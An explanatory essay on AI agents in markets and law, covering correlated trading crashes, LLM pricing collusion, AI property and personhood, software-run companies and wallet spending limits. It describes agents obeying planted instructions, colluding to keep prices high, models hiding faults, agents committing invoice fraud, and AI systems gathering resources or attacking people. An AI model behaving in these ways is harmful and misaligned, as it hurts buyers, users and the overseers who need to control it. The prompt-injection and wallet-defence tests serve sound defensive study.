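People might also lose control within minutes. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered the same afternoon. Hadfield and Koh put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and say automated trading probably made this "flash crash" worse. Many automated traders could hold only limited amounts of stock, so they couldn't absorb the heavy selling. The programs were far simpler than today's agents and had no goals beyond their trading rules. Tomašev and colleagues fear that a similar crash in a highly permeable agent economy could spill over into the rest of the economy.

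*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a classification of crashes that AI could cause. In a herding crash, agents all make the same trade. In an error cascade, one agent's mistake leads to more mistakes. In a disinformation crash, false news misleads many agents at once. Exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, but few agent markets have anything similar.

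Agents are more likely to fail together if they think alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much of their error remains when many agents trade at once. Suppose N agents each trade with some error of variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

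Variation specific to each agent averages out as more agents join, but variation they share doesn't. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trading that wasn't a response to a wrong price. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model and couldn't fall below 0.010 however many models were used. Pairs of more capable models were also more alike, whether or not the same company had made them. Using several companies' models may therefore help less than one would hope.

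Similar behaviour among AI agents is useful when the agents are right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed an asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They then had every AI trader read the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When AI systems did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline.

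This result probably overstates the danger. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured whether they would follow planted instructions. All the AI traders in each run used the same model, and no human investors were there to profit by betting against them. But a real attacker could plant instructions too, and human investors may not be quick enough to stop the first fall.

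Consulting more copies of a model doesn't help much either. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) calculates that ten forecasters built on the same model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for one forecaster alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so the other nine may not have affected accuracy.

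Small differences between agents sometimes help a group avoid sending every request to the same resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared two resources. To finish all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to one resource and at least two to the other. When every agent in a group saw the same number in its prompt, none of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs, and 17 sent all nine requests to one resource and finished six. When the agents in each group saw different numbers, nine groups finished all eight. The overall split of requests between the two resources hardly changed, but the agents in a group no longer all chose the same one.

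### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' agents could also harm buyers by keeping prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds and saw each other's past prices. Hadfield and Koh report that independent agents in such experiments can settle on prices above the competitive level, and that German petrol stations provide some real-world evidence from 2017. Competition law may not cover this behaviour, because it mostly targets agreements between people.

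The effect depends on how companies set up their agents. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a new price every round after reading their rivals' past prices. Agents that updated less often, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

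Collusion also depends on the number of sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents that valued future profits raised prices 36% above the competitive level, but four raised them only 11% and five 3%. Collusion also broke down when a different kind of pricing program joined. A city's bread market would probably have enough sellers to avoid this problem, but customers' agents may reduce competition by concentrating on a few of them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that customers' agents concentrated on fewer sellers than people did in the same experiment.

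High prices don't prove that the agents have formed a cartel, because a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the others. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such punishment by copying a simulated market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and watching how its rival responded. Of nine untrained pricing agents, only one punished the cut. The others mostly followed fixed rules that ignored the rival, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

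Customers pay too much in either case, but a new seller can undercut a high price set by a fixed rule and win customers, whereas it may give up if the agents punish price cuts. Tran and Yu showed that a model can learn this punishment in training. In four of nine training runs against a rival that undercut it, a small model learned to match price cuts closely enough that the rival no longer gained by undercutting.

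### What ownership, taxes and votes can do

People who doubt that control could be lost gradually point out that every company that uses agents has an owner, and that AI systems can't yet legally own anything. The owners will therefore keep receiving the profits and can spend them on what people want. This is a good answer to the fear that money will stop reaching people. But ownership doesn't help people who own very little, and owners who leave every spending decision to agents may have an income without much influence.

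Governments could tax the profits and share out the revenue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests concentrating it on people who lose their jobs, and argues that taxes may discourage AI systems less than they discourage people, because AI systems may not value leisure. People would also keep the right to vote and to regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. Governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less, and citizens who lived on its payments would find it harder to object. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the text that AI models process, uses the same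 comparison to argue that governments should pass the tax while they still have a reason to.

The comparison with oil states is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become poor. *Position* says most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but both countries have high average incomes. Their citizens have received free schooling and health care from governments they can't vote out. That resembles relative disempowerment, and many people would object to it even if they were comfortable.

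Earlier automation raised living standards, and labour's share of US income stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but think AI could break the pattern. People still had to decide what to calculate when they used a calculator, but an AI system might make that decision as well as do the arithmetic. People displaced from one task could then find that AI was also better at the next. This depends on AI systems becoming better than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment commonly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while many jobs still needed people, wages would continue to give them influence.

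Retired people are perhaps the most encouraging case. The economy no longer depends on their labour, but in many countries they live well because they have savings, pensions and votes. However, they rely on younger people who pay taxes, staff the hospitals and expect to retire one day too. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and AI systems would do the work.

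## Who owns an AI system's money and who answers for it

As long as people own the agents that run an economy, its profits belong to people. But owning money, controlling it and being liable for harm done with it are separate things. Someone owns money if a court would award it to them in a dispute, controls it if they can spend it, and is liable if a court would make them compensate the people harmed by its use.

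Suppose a translator gives an AI agent the only private key to a wallet with $500 and tells it to find clients. The agent controls the money, but the translator owns it. If the agent collects $20,000 through fake invoices and then loses everything in bad trades, the translator may still owe the victims the full $20,000. If the money is still in the wallet, a judge can order the translator to hand it over, but the translator can't obey without the key. If the wallet holds stablecoins, a company that freezes them has some control over them without owning them or being liable for the invoices.

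### When the responsible person is missing

Software owns nothing under current law. LoPucki (2018) explains in *Algorithmic Entities* that the law treats an algorithm as property. An agent's earnings therefore normally belong to the person or company it works for.

Courts look for a person or company to hold responsible too. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in which a federal judge in 2025 let product liability claims proceed against the developers of the chatbot involved. But it isn't always obvious which person or company is liable. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that US law hasn't settled whether an AI system is a product, a service or something else. The translator's victims might have to choose between suing the translator, the company that sold the agent and the company that trained its model.

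If the translator dies, the money in the wallet passes to the heirs, who can't spend it without the key. Hu and Fangting imagine a family with a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address to send them to. It is also unclear whether the heirs should pay for harm the agent does later. They never decided to run the agent and may not know that it exists. If there are no heirs, many legal systems give the property to the state, which couldn't spend the money without the key either.

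Hu and Fangting suggest that the law of animals could help. The owner of a domestic animal answers for it, while a wild animal belongs to nobody until someone captures it. Many places make it a crime to abandon a pet, so that fewer animals have no one responsible for them. A similar law could punish people who abandon agents, and a bounty could reward anyone who brought an ownerless agent back under control. The bounty would work poorly for an agent whose key is in sealed hardware, because a captor could switch off the machine but not take the money.

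If nobody knows who deployed an agent, someone is still liable in principle, but the victims don't know whom to sue. Qu and colleagues point out that people who expect liability to discourage dangerous agents assume the owner can be found. Liability can still discourage a company with offices and a reputation, but not someone who expects to stay anonymous.

If a deployer is known but can't stop the agent, victims could have a good claim against the deployer for compensation, because releasing something one can't stop may itself be careless. A criminal conviction is harder to get. In LoPucki's example, someone tells an algorithm to maximise its financial return, and it later arranges a crime. Prosecutors may be unable to prove that the person intended the crime, and may have to settle for a lesser charge of launching the algorithm recklessly. Legal scholars call this the accountability gap.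 Qu and colleagues add that the gap may widen as an agent changes its strategies and produces copies, because its behaviour becomes harder to trace to anything its developer did.

### A company with nobody in it

An agent that can't own money might be able to run a company that does. The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed this in 2014 in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a common American form of business whose owners, known as members, usually don't have to pay its debts. A private contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

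1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and the equipment it runs on to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The software still owns nothing, and the company owns both the money and the software that runs the company. But no person inside the company can overrule the software, which can use the company to buy land, sign contracts and sue people. Bayern stresses that the software needn't be intelligent. The software must have a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. The company must obey the same laws as any other, and a state could still go to court to dissolve it.

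The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the last step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and Scherer argues that a company without members stops being an LLC, except perhaps for a short time. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC survive the loss of its last member in some situations. Virginia's statute provides for an LLC that starts with no members. Bayern also thinks Scherer's real objection is that the result seems too absurd for courts to accept.

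LoPucki also finds Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable, but accepts another version that avoids the problem. The founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both. Each company then has a member, but neither has a human one. Bayern also describes a company with a thousand human members scattered around the world, where any change needs 990 votes. The founder pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no, so no proposal can get more than 980 votes and the members can't change anything.

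Scherer's objection may defeat the company with no members, but it is much weaker against these alternatives. Courts in other states usually apply the law of the state where a company is registered when deciding who runs it, so a founder needs only one state to allow the arrangement. The operating agreement is also private, so a court might never see it. Bayern adds that a founder could invent a member. That would be fraud, but if such fraud is easy, an agent with a dishonest helper has little need for Bayern's legal technique.

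### What a company would add

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company that an algorithm controls without any human, and he considers such entities a threat to humanity. An algorithm could pose as a person to rent an office or open a bank account, but the lie might come out at any time, and business partners would eventually expect to meet that person. A company would give the algorithm a real legal identity, and nobody finds it strange when a company sends a different employee to each meeting.

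Bayern answers that an algorithm can do all of this with the help of one willing person, so a company without people adds little danger. LoPucki disagrees for three reasons. Almost any human accomplice would refuse to go beyond some point, and the police can threaten an accomplice with prison. An algorithm can also copy itself and register another company far more easily than it can recruit another accomplice. Suppose ten jurisdictions are each 90% likely to ban algorithmic entities. If an algorithm has a company in all ten, an average of one will survive. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 65%.

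The argument about accomplices seems right, but it matters most for crimes that nearly everyone would refuse to help with. Plenty of people would help an agent send dubious invoices in exchange for a share of the money. LoPucki also expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where having nobody to arrest is an advantage. They would still have to hire people for physical work, and the police could arrest or question those people.

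LoPucki tested how little Delaware requires by registering BA 230 Corporation, which has no board of directors and is managed by another company. LoPucki also describes a study published in 2011, in which the political scientist J. C. Sharman approached 54 businesses that set up companies for customers. Seventeen were willing to do so without independent proof of Sharman's identity. Sharman formed a Nevada company whose registration papers didn't name him, and opened an account for it with one of the five largest American banks. The bank accepted a scan of a driving licence with an out-of-date address. These checks were weak, but an AI agent would still have needed somebody's licence or a convincing forgery.

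LoPucki thinks governments could prevent algorithmic entities only by banning them, making every company disclose the people behind it, tracing money across borders as it moves, and regulating the most capable AI systems directly. LoPucki doubts that they will. Many governments earn money by registering companies and compete to make registration attractive. In 2004, fees and taxes from this business supplied 27% of Delaware's budget. When LoPucki wrote in 2018, a US disclosure bill had little chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

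### States that rule out AI personhood

According to AI Frontiers, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills since 2022 to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons, and four states have enacted them: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Utah's law forbids every government body in the state to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and lists AI alongside bodies of water and atmospheric gases (Utah Legislature, 2024). Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms and any type of machine from the definition of "person". It entered the state's public acts on 28 April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

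These laws change little for now, since AI systems had no legal personality before. AI Frontiers says their main effect is to stop judges from recognising it later. Other bills go further. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* deals with money directly:

- An AI system could not own financial accounts, digital assets or any other property.
- Anything it earned or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.
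- It could not be a director, officer or manager of a company.
- The owner or user would answer for the harm it caused, and a developer could also be liable for a defect.
- Calling a system "aligned" would not by itself excuse anyone.

The bill would settle the translator's case fairly well, but not every case. Often one company develops an agent, another deploys it and a third operates it, and the bill doesn't explain how they should divide the agent's earnings. It also assigns the money to the deployer even when nobody can find them. The ban on AI managers is the clearest attempt in these bills to prevent companies run by software. It might not stop Bayern's company, which has no manager and follows a contract that refers to the software's decisions, especially if the founder registered it in another state. AI Frontiers points out that the four enacted laws also don't address whether software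 can run a company.

Legislators have different reasons for supporting these bills. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, cites the religious doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, which the House passed by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Democratic legislator in Kentucky is introducing a bill to prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

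The Regulatory Review accepts the worry about liability but objects that none of the bills it examined expires or requires a review as the science of consciousness develops. It proposes a ban that lapses after ten years unless legislators renew it. This would address much of the objection while keeping companies liable in the meantime. Consciousness also matters less to questions about money than one might think from these debates, because companies own property and pay fines without being conscious.

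### Property as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue those who harmed them. Their argument concerns powerful future systems with their own goals. People could switch off or retrain such a system, and it might be able to disempower people. Salib and Goldstein use game theory to argue that this would give each side a reason to strike first.

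The numbers below are invented to show how this works. In each cell, the first number is the value of the outcome to people and the second is its value to the AI system:

| | The AI system keeps the peace | The AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **People attack** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the AI system does, people do better by attacking. They get 7 instead of 5 if it doesn't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. The same is true for the AI system, so both sides attack and get 1, although each would have got 5 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

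Salib and Goldstein want to change the outcome through many small trades that benefit both sides. If trade gives each side an extra 0.5 a year and has a 90% chance each year of continuing, it is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total. Keeping the peace is then worth 10 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 7.

Such trade requires legal rights because one side often has to perform first. Suppose a company offers an AI system a large amount of computing time for designing a drug. Without a right to enforce the contract, the system could deliver the design and get nothing. Even if it received the computing time, it could lose it the next day if it had no property rights. A system that foresaw this would have no reason to do the work. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be harmed needlessly, like the protection some animals have, would make little difference, presumably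 because it wouldn't create any trade for the two sides to lose.

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they add that the idea is less radical than it sounds, because the law already gives these rights to companies and states, which are also powerful and not human. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* also makes the economic case that property and contract rights would help society benefit from AI workers, which might speed up progress as much as a new Industrial Revolution.

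The game theory shows that trade can make peace stable, but not that it will bring peace about. In the example, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Trade can therefore help only if each side already trusts the other. The result also depends on neither side being able to win with few losses. If the AI system could gain 12 by attacking instead of 7, trade worth 5 wouldn't stop it. And if people could safely retrain the system whenever they liked, they wouldn't need to bargain with it.

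*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI system should own its weights (the numbers that make up its model) and the computing power it needs to exist. Nobody could take these away, just as nobody may take a person's organs. The paper predicts that AI systems would support this arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another. But AI Frontiers suggests that a judge might punish a lawbreaking system by barring it from using computing power, and this important penalty would be hard to impose if the system had an inalienable right to that power.

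*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) finds less conflict between rights and safety. It points out that people can take an AI system offline for a while without permanently harming it, which they can't do to a human. That is a good argument for allowing temporary shutdowns, but it doesn't settle what should happen if an investigation finds the system too dangerous to turn back on.

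### Paying AI systems without giving them rights

People could also reward AI systems for good behaviour without letting them own anything. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a plan by Gabriel Weil, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. Weil asks why an AI agent would obey the law or keep a contract if it gained nothing from it. Under the plan, trusted people hold the contractual rights on the agent's behalf and can go to court if the other side doesn't pay. They also personally promise the agent that they will use the payment as it asks, but the agent can't enforce this promise.

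A developer could use the same method to reward honesty, for example by promising $10,000 to a trusted person if a model reveals a fault it has hidden in its own code. The trusted person might then spend the money on research the model chose. The model would never hold the money, so it couldn't secretly rent a server with it, and the trusted person could refuse a dangerous request.

Paying a model to confess its faults would work only if the model believed it would be paid. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting something it values at $1,000 by keeping quiet, which is worth $100 on average. If people promise it $120 to confess, it should do so only if it thinks they are at least 83% likely to pay. Developers often test models with invented situations, and a model that has learned to expect invented offers may not believe a real one. Payment could also encourage a model to create faults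 in order to report them. Developers could discourage this by paying only for faults that arose before the model knew about the offer.

### The case against property and personhood

The simplest objection to AI property rights is that they would give AI systems the resources people fear they will acquire. AI Frontiers warns that a capable system could use property, contracts and companies to gather wealth or political power at everyone else's expense, although a powerful enough system might do so without legal rights. Copying would make this worse, because if each copy of a system counted as a person, a developer could create a million persons in an afternoon. AI Frontiers therefore suggests narrower bans, for example on AI systems voting or using bank accounts and the stock market.

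Property rights for AI systems would also weaken the best argument against fears of gradual disempowerment, which is that agents' profits end up with human owners. A company's profits eventually reach its shareholders, but an AI system that owned its earnings would have no shareholders or heirs. If it invested $1 million at 5% a year, it would have about $130 million after a century. Governments could tax this money, but LoPucki notes that American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on elections, and expects algorithmic entities to use that right to oppose their own regulation.

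Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. According to Catholic World News, he also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. For example, if the translator's agent were a legal person, the translator could argue that the agent alone owed the victims $20,000, even though the agent would have no money to pay them. A company could also deliberately give its riskiest work to an AI system with almost no money. People already misuse companies in this way. Ohio's bill would let victims pursue a parent company that had intentionally left an AI subsidiary with too little money.

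This objection applies to Salib and Goldstein's proposal only if the AI system's liability replaces human liability. A court could hold both the AI system and a human responsible, as it can with an employee and an employer. But every extra defendant gives the others someone to blame, and the victims might spend years finding out who should pay.

### A legal person that can only lose

Qu and colleagues discuss giving an AI system a limited legal personality that consists mostly of duties and doesn't include humanlike rights. Victims could sue the system, and a court could fine it or order it to stop. The law could require it to carry insurance or deposit money as a bond to pay for harm. Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could shield the people behind an agent from liability. They would therefore let the authorities seize the agent's assets and also keep the people who deploy it or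 profit from it liable, especially if those people left out required safeguards.

Suppose an agent that has posted a $20,000 bond and holds $3,000 in its wallet causes $50,000 of harm. The victims receive $23,000 from the bond and wallet and claim the other $27,000 from the deployer. If the deployer has disappeared, they still get the $23,000, while under present law they might get nothing. Someone who profits from the agent may also be easier to find than the person who launched it. For example, if the agent regularly sends part of its surplus to its developer, the payments leave a trail.

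A bond protects victims better than money in an agent's own wallet, because a court can't take bitcoin from an agent that has the only key. An agent that expected to lose a lawsuit could also send its money to a copy of itself, and the victims would have to prove that the two were the same defendant. A bond avoids both problems because somebody else already holds the money. But bonds are most needed for agents whose deployers ignore the law, and those agents would not have one unless hosting companies or customers refused to deal with them without it.

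### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Supporters and opponents of AI property rights both assume, on evidence that is still thin, that future AI systems will want resources. If AI systems don't want resources, trade won't give them a reason to remain peaceful, and they won't build up fortunes. The Pope's objection doesn't depend on this assumption, because companies could use AI personhood to escape liability whatever AI systems want.

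The sides also differ on whether the threat of losing money would restrain an AI system. LoPucki says that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity from its goals, only from particular ways of pursuing them. That may be enough for Salib and Goldstein's argument, because the law mostly needs to deter people from particular methods of getting rich, such as theft and fraud, even if they still want to be rich. But a fine deters a system only if it expects to get caught and can't hide its money, and self-custody makes hiding money easier.

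The case for trade depends even more on the balance of power. It applies while AI systems are too strong for people to control easily but too weak to take what they want. Property rights could help both sides through this period if it is long, but if it is short, AI systems might use the rights to become rich and then no longer need the trade. Salib and Goldstein's opponents can reasonably fear this even if they accept the game theory.

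Finally, they disagree about which mistake would be harder to correct. The Regulatory Review says that the state bans settle the question of AI personhood permanently, but a legislature can repeal an ordinary law with another vote. Taking property back from AI systems that had grown rich could be much harder, particularly if they had lawyers, political allies and savings in bitcoin.

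## Limits built into wallets and payment protocols

Courts usually act after an agent has done harm, but a principal can limit in advance how much money the agent can move. The simplest way is to keep little money in the agent's wallet. If the wallet holds $50, the principal can lose at most $50 from it, although the agent might still run up debts in the principal's name.

A principal could also tell the agent not to spend more than $50, which works only if the agent complies. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls this soft enforcement. With hard enforcement, a separate program counts what the agent has used and stops it at the limit, whether or not the agent cooperates. The agent can still slightly exceed a hard limit. If the budget covers the cost of running the AI model, for example, the program can count the cost of a step only after the model has finished it.

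### Who enforces each limit

A developer can write any of the following safeguards into the agent's own software, where they help against honest mistakes. But an agent that misbehaves could ignore them, or change them if it can edit its own code. They hold against such an agent only if a smart contract or a company enforces them:

| Safeguard | How it works | Who can enforce it from outside the agent |
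|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Blocks a payment that is too large or takes the day's total over a limit | A smart contract, wallet company or bank |
| Rate limit | Blocks payments that come too quickly | A smart contract, wallet company or bank |
| Approved recipients | Blocks payments to anyone not on a list | A smart contract, wallet company or bank |
| Expiring key | Ends the agent's permission at a set time | A smart contract or wallet company |
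| Several signatures | Moves money only if, say, two of three key holders sign | The blockchain or a smart contract, if the agent holds only one key |
| Human approval | Holds payments above a threshold until a person agrees | A smart contract, wallet company or bank |
| Delayed or reversible settlement | Leaves time to cancel a payment, or lets someone return the money | A smart contract that holds the money, or a bank or card network |
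| Circuit breaker | Stops all payments after an unusual pattern | A smart contract, wallet company or bank |
| Revocation | Cancels the agent's key or card | A smart contract, wallet company or bank |

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) gives the example of a smart contract that lets an agent spend 10 USDC a day on cloud services and requires its owner's approval for anything more. The contract can add up the day's payments but can't check what they buy, so in practice "cloud services" has to mean a list of addresses that belong to cloud companies.

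A loose spending limit can also override a strict one. In the wallet design of *AESP* (2026), an agent may have several spending policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them allows it. If an everyday policy allows $100 and a forgotten emergency policy allows $500, the agent's real limit is $500. *AESP* therefore requires a person to authorise any change that gives an agent more freedom. It also counts payments that the agent has requested but not completed, so the agent can't get around a daily budget by making several requests at once.

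Delays are useful for large transfers but not for the one-cent purchases that x402 handles, because the seller won't hand over the data until the payment is final. Extra signatures help only if the other signers judge the payment independently, which copies of the same AI model may not do. A circuit breaker that trips at 50 payments an hour won't stop a thief who makes 40, and it may interrupt a legitimate agent on a busy day.

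### Buying a pair of shoes through AP2

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let merchants and payment companies check what a user has authorised an agent to buy. It works with cards and is also meant to support stablecoins. The protocol uses digitally signed permissions called mandates. The merchant checks a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and the payment companies check a payment mandate, which covers the money. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to arrange, and a closed mandate authorises one specific order.

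AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. If the user isn't present for the final order, the purchase goes as follows:

1. **Conditions.** The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair of the shoes from one named merchant. It also drafts an open payment mandate for up to $200, payable only to that merchant. Both expire after an hour.
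2. **Approval.** The user reads the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs ordinary code instead of an AI model, and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen signs the mandates, which name the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. The user can then leave.
3. **Order.** The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs it. The price is $199.
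4. **Closed mandates.** The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate with its own key. Both contain a code computed from the merchant's order, so neither works for a different order.
5. **Payment check.** The company that provides the user's card details checks the signatures, the merchant, the expiry time and whether $199 is within the limit. It then issues a payment token for this purchase.
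6. **Merchant check.** The merchant checks that the order matches the checkout mandates and has its payment processor take the money.
7. **Receipts.** The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

If the price were $201, the payment company would refuse. The merchant could also ask the user to come back and confirm the purchase, for example if the conditions were unclear.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses AI agents. But the limit on reusing mandates depends partly on the agent's side. In the sample, the agent signs the closed checkout mandate 19 seconds after the user's approval, and the open mandates remain valid for the rest of the hour. A misled agent might try to use them for a second pair. The rules forbid this, and the non-AI part of the shopping software is supposed to prevent it. Payment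 companies may reject a duplicate but don't have to, so a short expiry time matters even when the spending cap is low.

### What a signature can't prove

A mandate proves that whoever controls a particular key approved certain terms, and that nobody has changed them since. With the receipts, it shows whether the purchase met those terms, which would help settle a dispute over whether an agent had permission to spend $199.

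An approved mandate doesn't prove that the agent understood the user. The agent writes the conditions, so if someone asks for running shoes and the agent drafts a mandate for gold sneakers, the user has to notice the mistake before approving it. Some wishes are also hard to express as conditions. A mandate can list acceptable products, merchants and prices, but the agent has to turn "comfortable enough for a wedding" into a list of products it believes are comfortable.

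A mandate also doesn't prove that nobody deceived the agent. A web page or product description may contain hidden instructions that an AI model follows as if they came from its user, which is called prompt injection. AP2's designers assume that developers can't prevent this, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the mandate's conditions to limit the damage. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that valid signatures don't guarantee that the user wanted a purchase if someone manipulated the information behind it. The researchers found no complete public AP2 system to examine and built their own, so their work shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

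The damage in the shoe example is small because the conditions are narrow. At worst, a deceived agent could buy an unwanted pair of shoes from a known merchant, or perhaps several pairs if nobody rejected the duplicates. A mandate to spend $1,000 with any merchant would offer much less protection. But a user who writes narrow mandates has to read and approve more of them.

### How much a wallet can lose

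Suppose an agent's wallet holds $2,000, and a smart contract enforces these limits:

- $20 per payment
- $100 per calendar day
- $40 per day to any one recipient, from a list of five approved recipients

At $40 each, the five recipients could receive $200 a day, but the daily cap limits the total to $100. The principal can therefore lose at most $100 for each calendar day on which the agent can pay, up to the $2,000 in the wallet. If only one recipient is dishonest, the maximum loss is $40 a day.

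If the agent goes wrong on Friday evening and its principal revokes its key on Monday morning, the loss can reach $400, because the agent can spend $100 on each of four calendar days. A limit of $100 in any 24-hour period would reduce this to $300 and stop the agent from spending $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after.

The $20 limit on each payment doesn't affect these totals, since an agent that makes one $20 payment a second reaches the daily cap in five seconds. It does limit the damage from a single misread price.

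A hundred agents with the same limits can lose a hundred times as much:

| When the principal revokes the keys | One agent | A hundred agents | A hundred agents with a shared cap of $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same day | $100 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Monday morning | $400 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| The following Friday morning | $800 | $80,000 | $8,000 |

The likelihood of the worst case depends on whether the agents fail together. Suppose each has a 1% chance of going wrong that weekend. If the failures are independent, on average one agent fails and the principal loses up to $400. If all the agents share a fault, there is a 1% chance that they all fail and the principal loses $40,000. The average loss is the same, but the principal might not be able to afford a $40,000 loss. As with trading agents, sharing a model makes a joint failure more likely.

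A limit on how much each agent can pay one recipient has the same problem. If the limit is $40 a day, a hundred agents could together send a dishonest recipient $4,000 a day without any of them exceeding it. A principal who runs many agents therefore needs shared limits on both total spending and payments to each recipient. But under shared limits, one faulty agent could use up the whole budget and leave the others unable to work.

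### Tests of wallet limits

In a small test, *APEX* (2026) found that a spending policy cut an agent's total spending by 27.3%, or $150. The policy blocked requests that went over budget, so only 52.8% of the agent's requests succeeded. Whether this was a good result depends on how many of the blocked requests the principal would have wanted.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) measured both harm prevented and honest work blocked. The tests used a simulated blockchain and a wallet that held about $1.85 million. They included 140 scenarios in which someone had misled the agent or interfered with its transactions, and 120 honest scenarios.

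| Defence | Harmful cases prevented | Honest cases allowed | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation before signing | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Simulation, plus conditions enforced by the wallet's contract | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The list of approved contracts and recipients failed when an attack used something on the list. Simulation failed because it predicts a transaction's effects at the time of the check, and conditions can change before the blockchain executes the transaction. For example, the owner of a token could raise its transfer fee in between. The strongest defence also had the wallet's smart contract check the result, such as the amount the intended recipient received, and cancel the whole transaction if it fell short.

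Ghosh also had an AI model review the transactions in about half of the scenarios, and it prevented 58.3% of the harmful ones. When the model also saw the simulations, it caught more fake trading services. But for one of the attacks that relied on a later change, it approved all five cases with the simulation, compared with two of five without it.

In all nine cases where the strongest defence failed, the money was stolen slowly, through a series of trades that each lost about 1.8%, below the 3% that the wallet allowed. A budget of $5,000 per session kept the losses to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without any defence. An attacker who controls an agent can therefore take nearly everything its limits allow, and could do so again in the next session.

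Ghosh designed both the strongest defence and the attacks, so these percentages aren't estimates of how well the defences would work in practice. The reasons for the failures are more informative. The results suggest that a principal needs to cap total losses even if every payment passes a careful check.

### Why people approve bad payments

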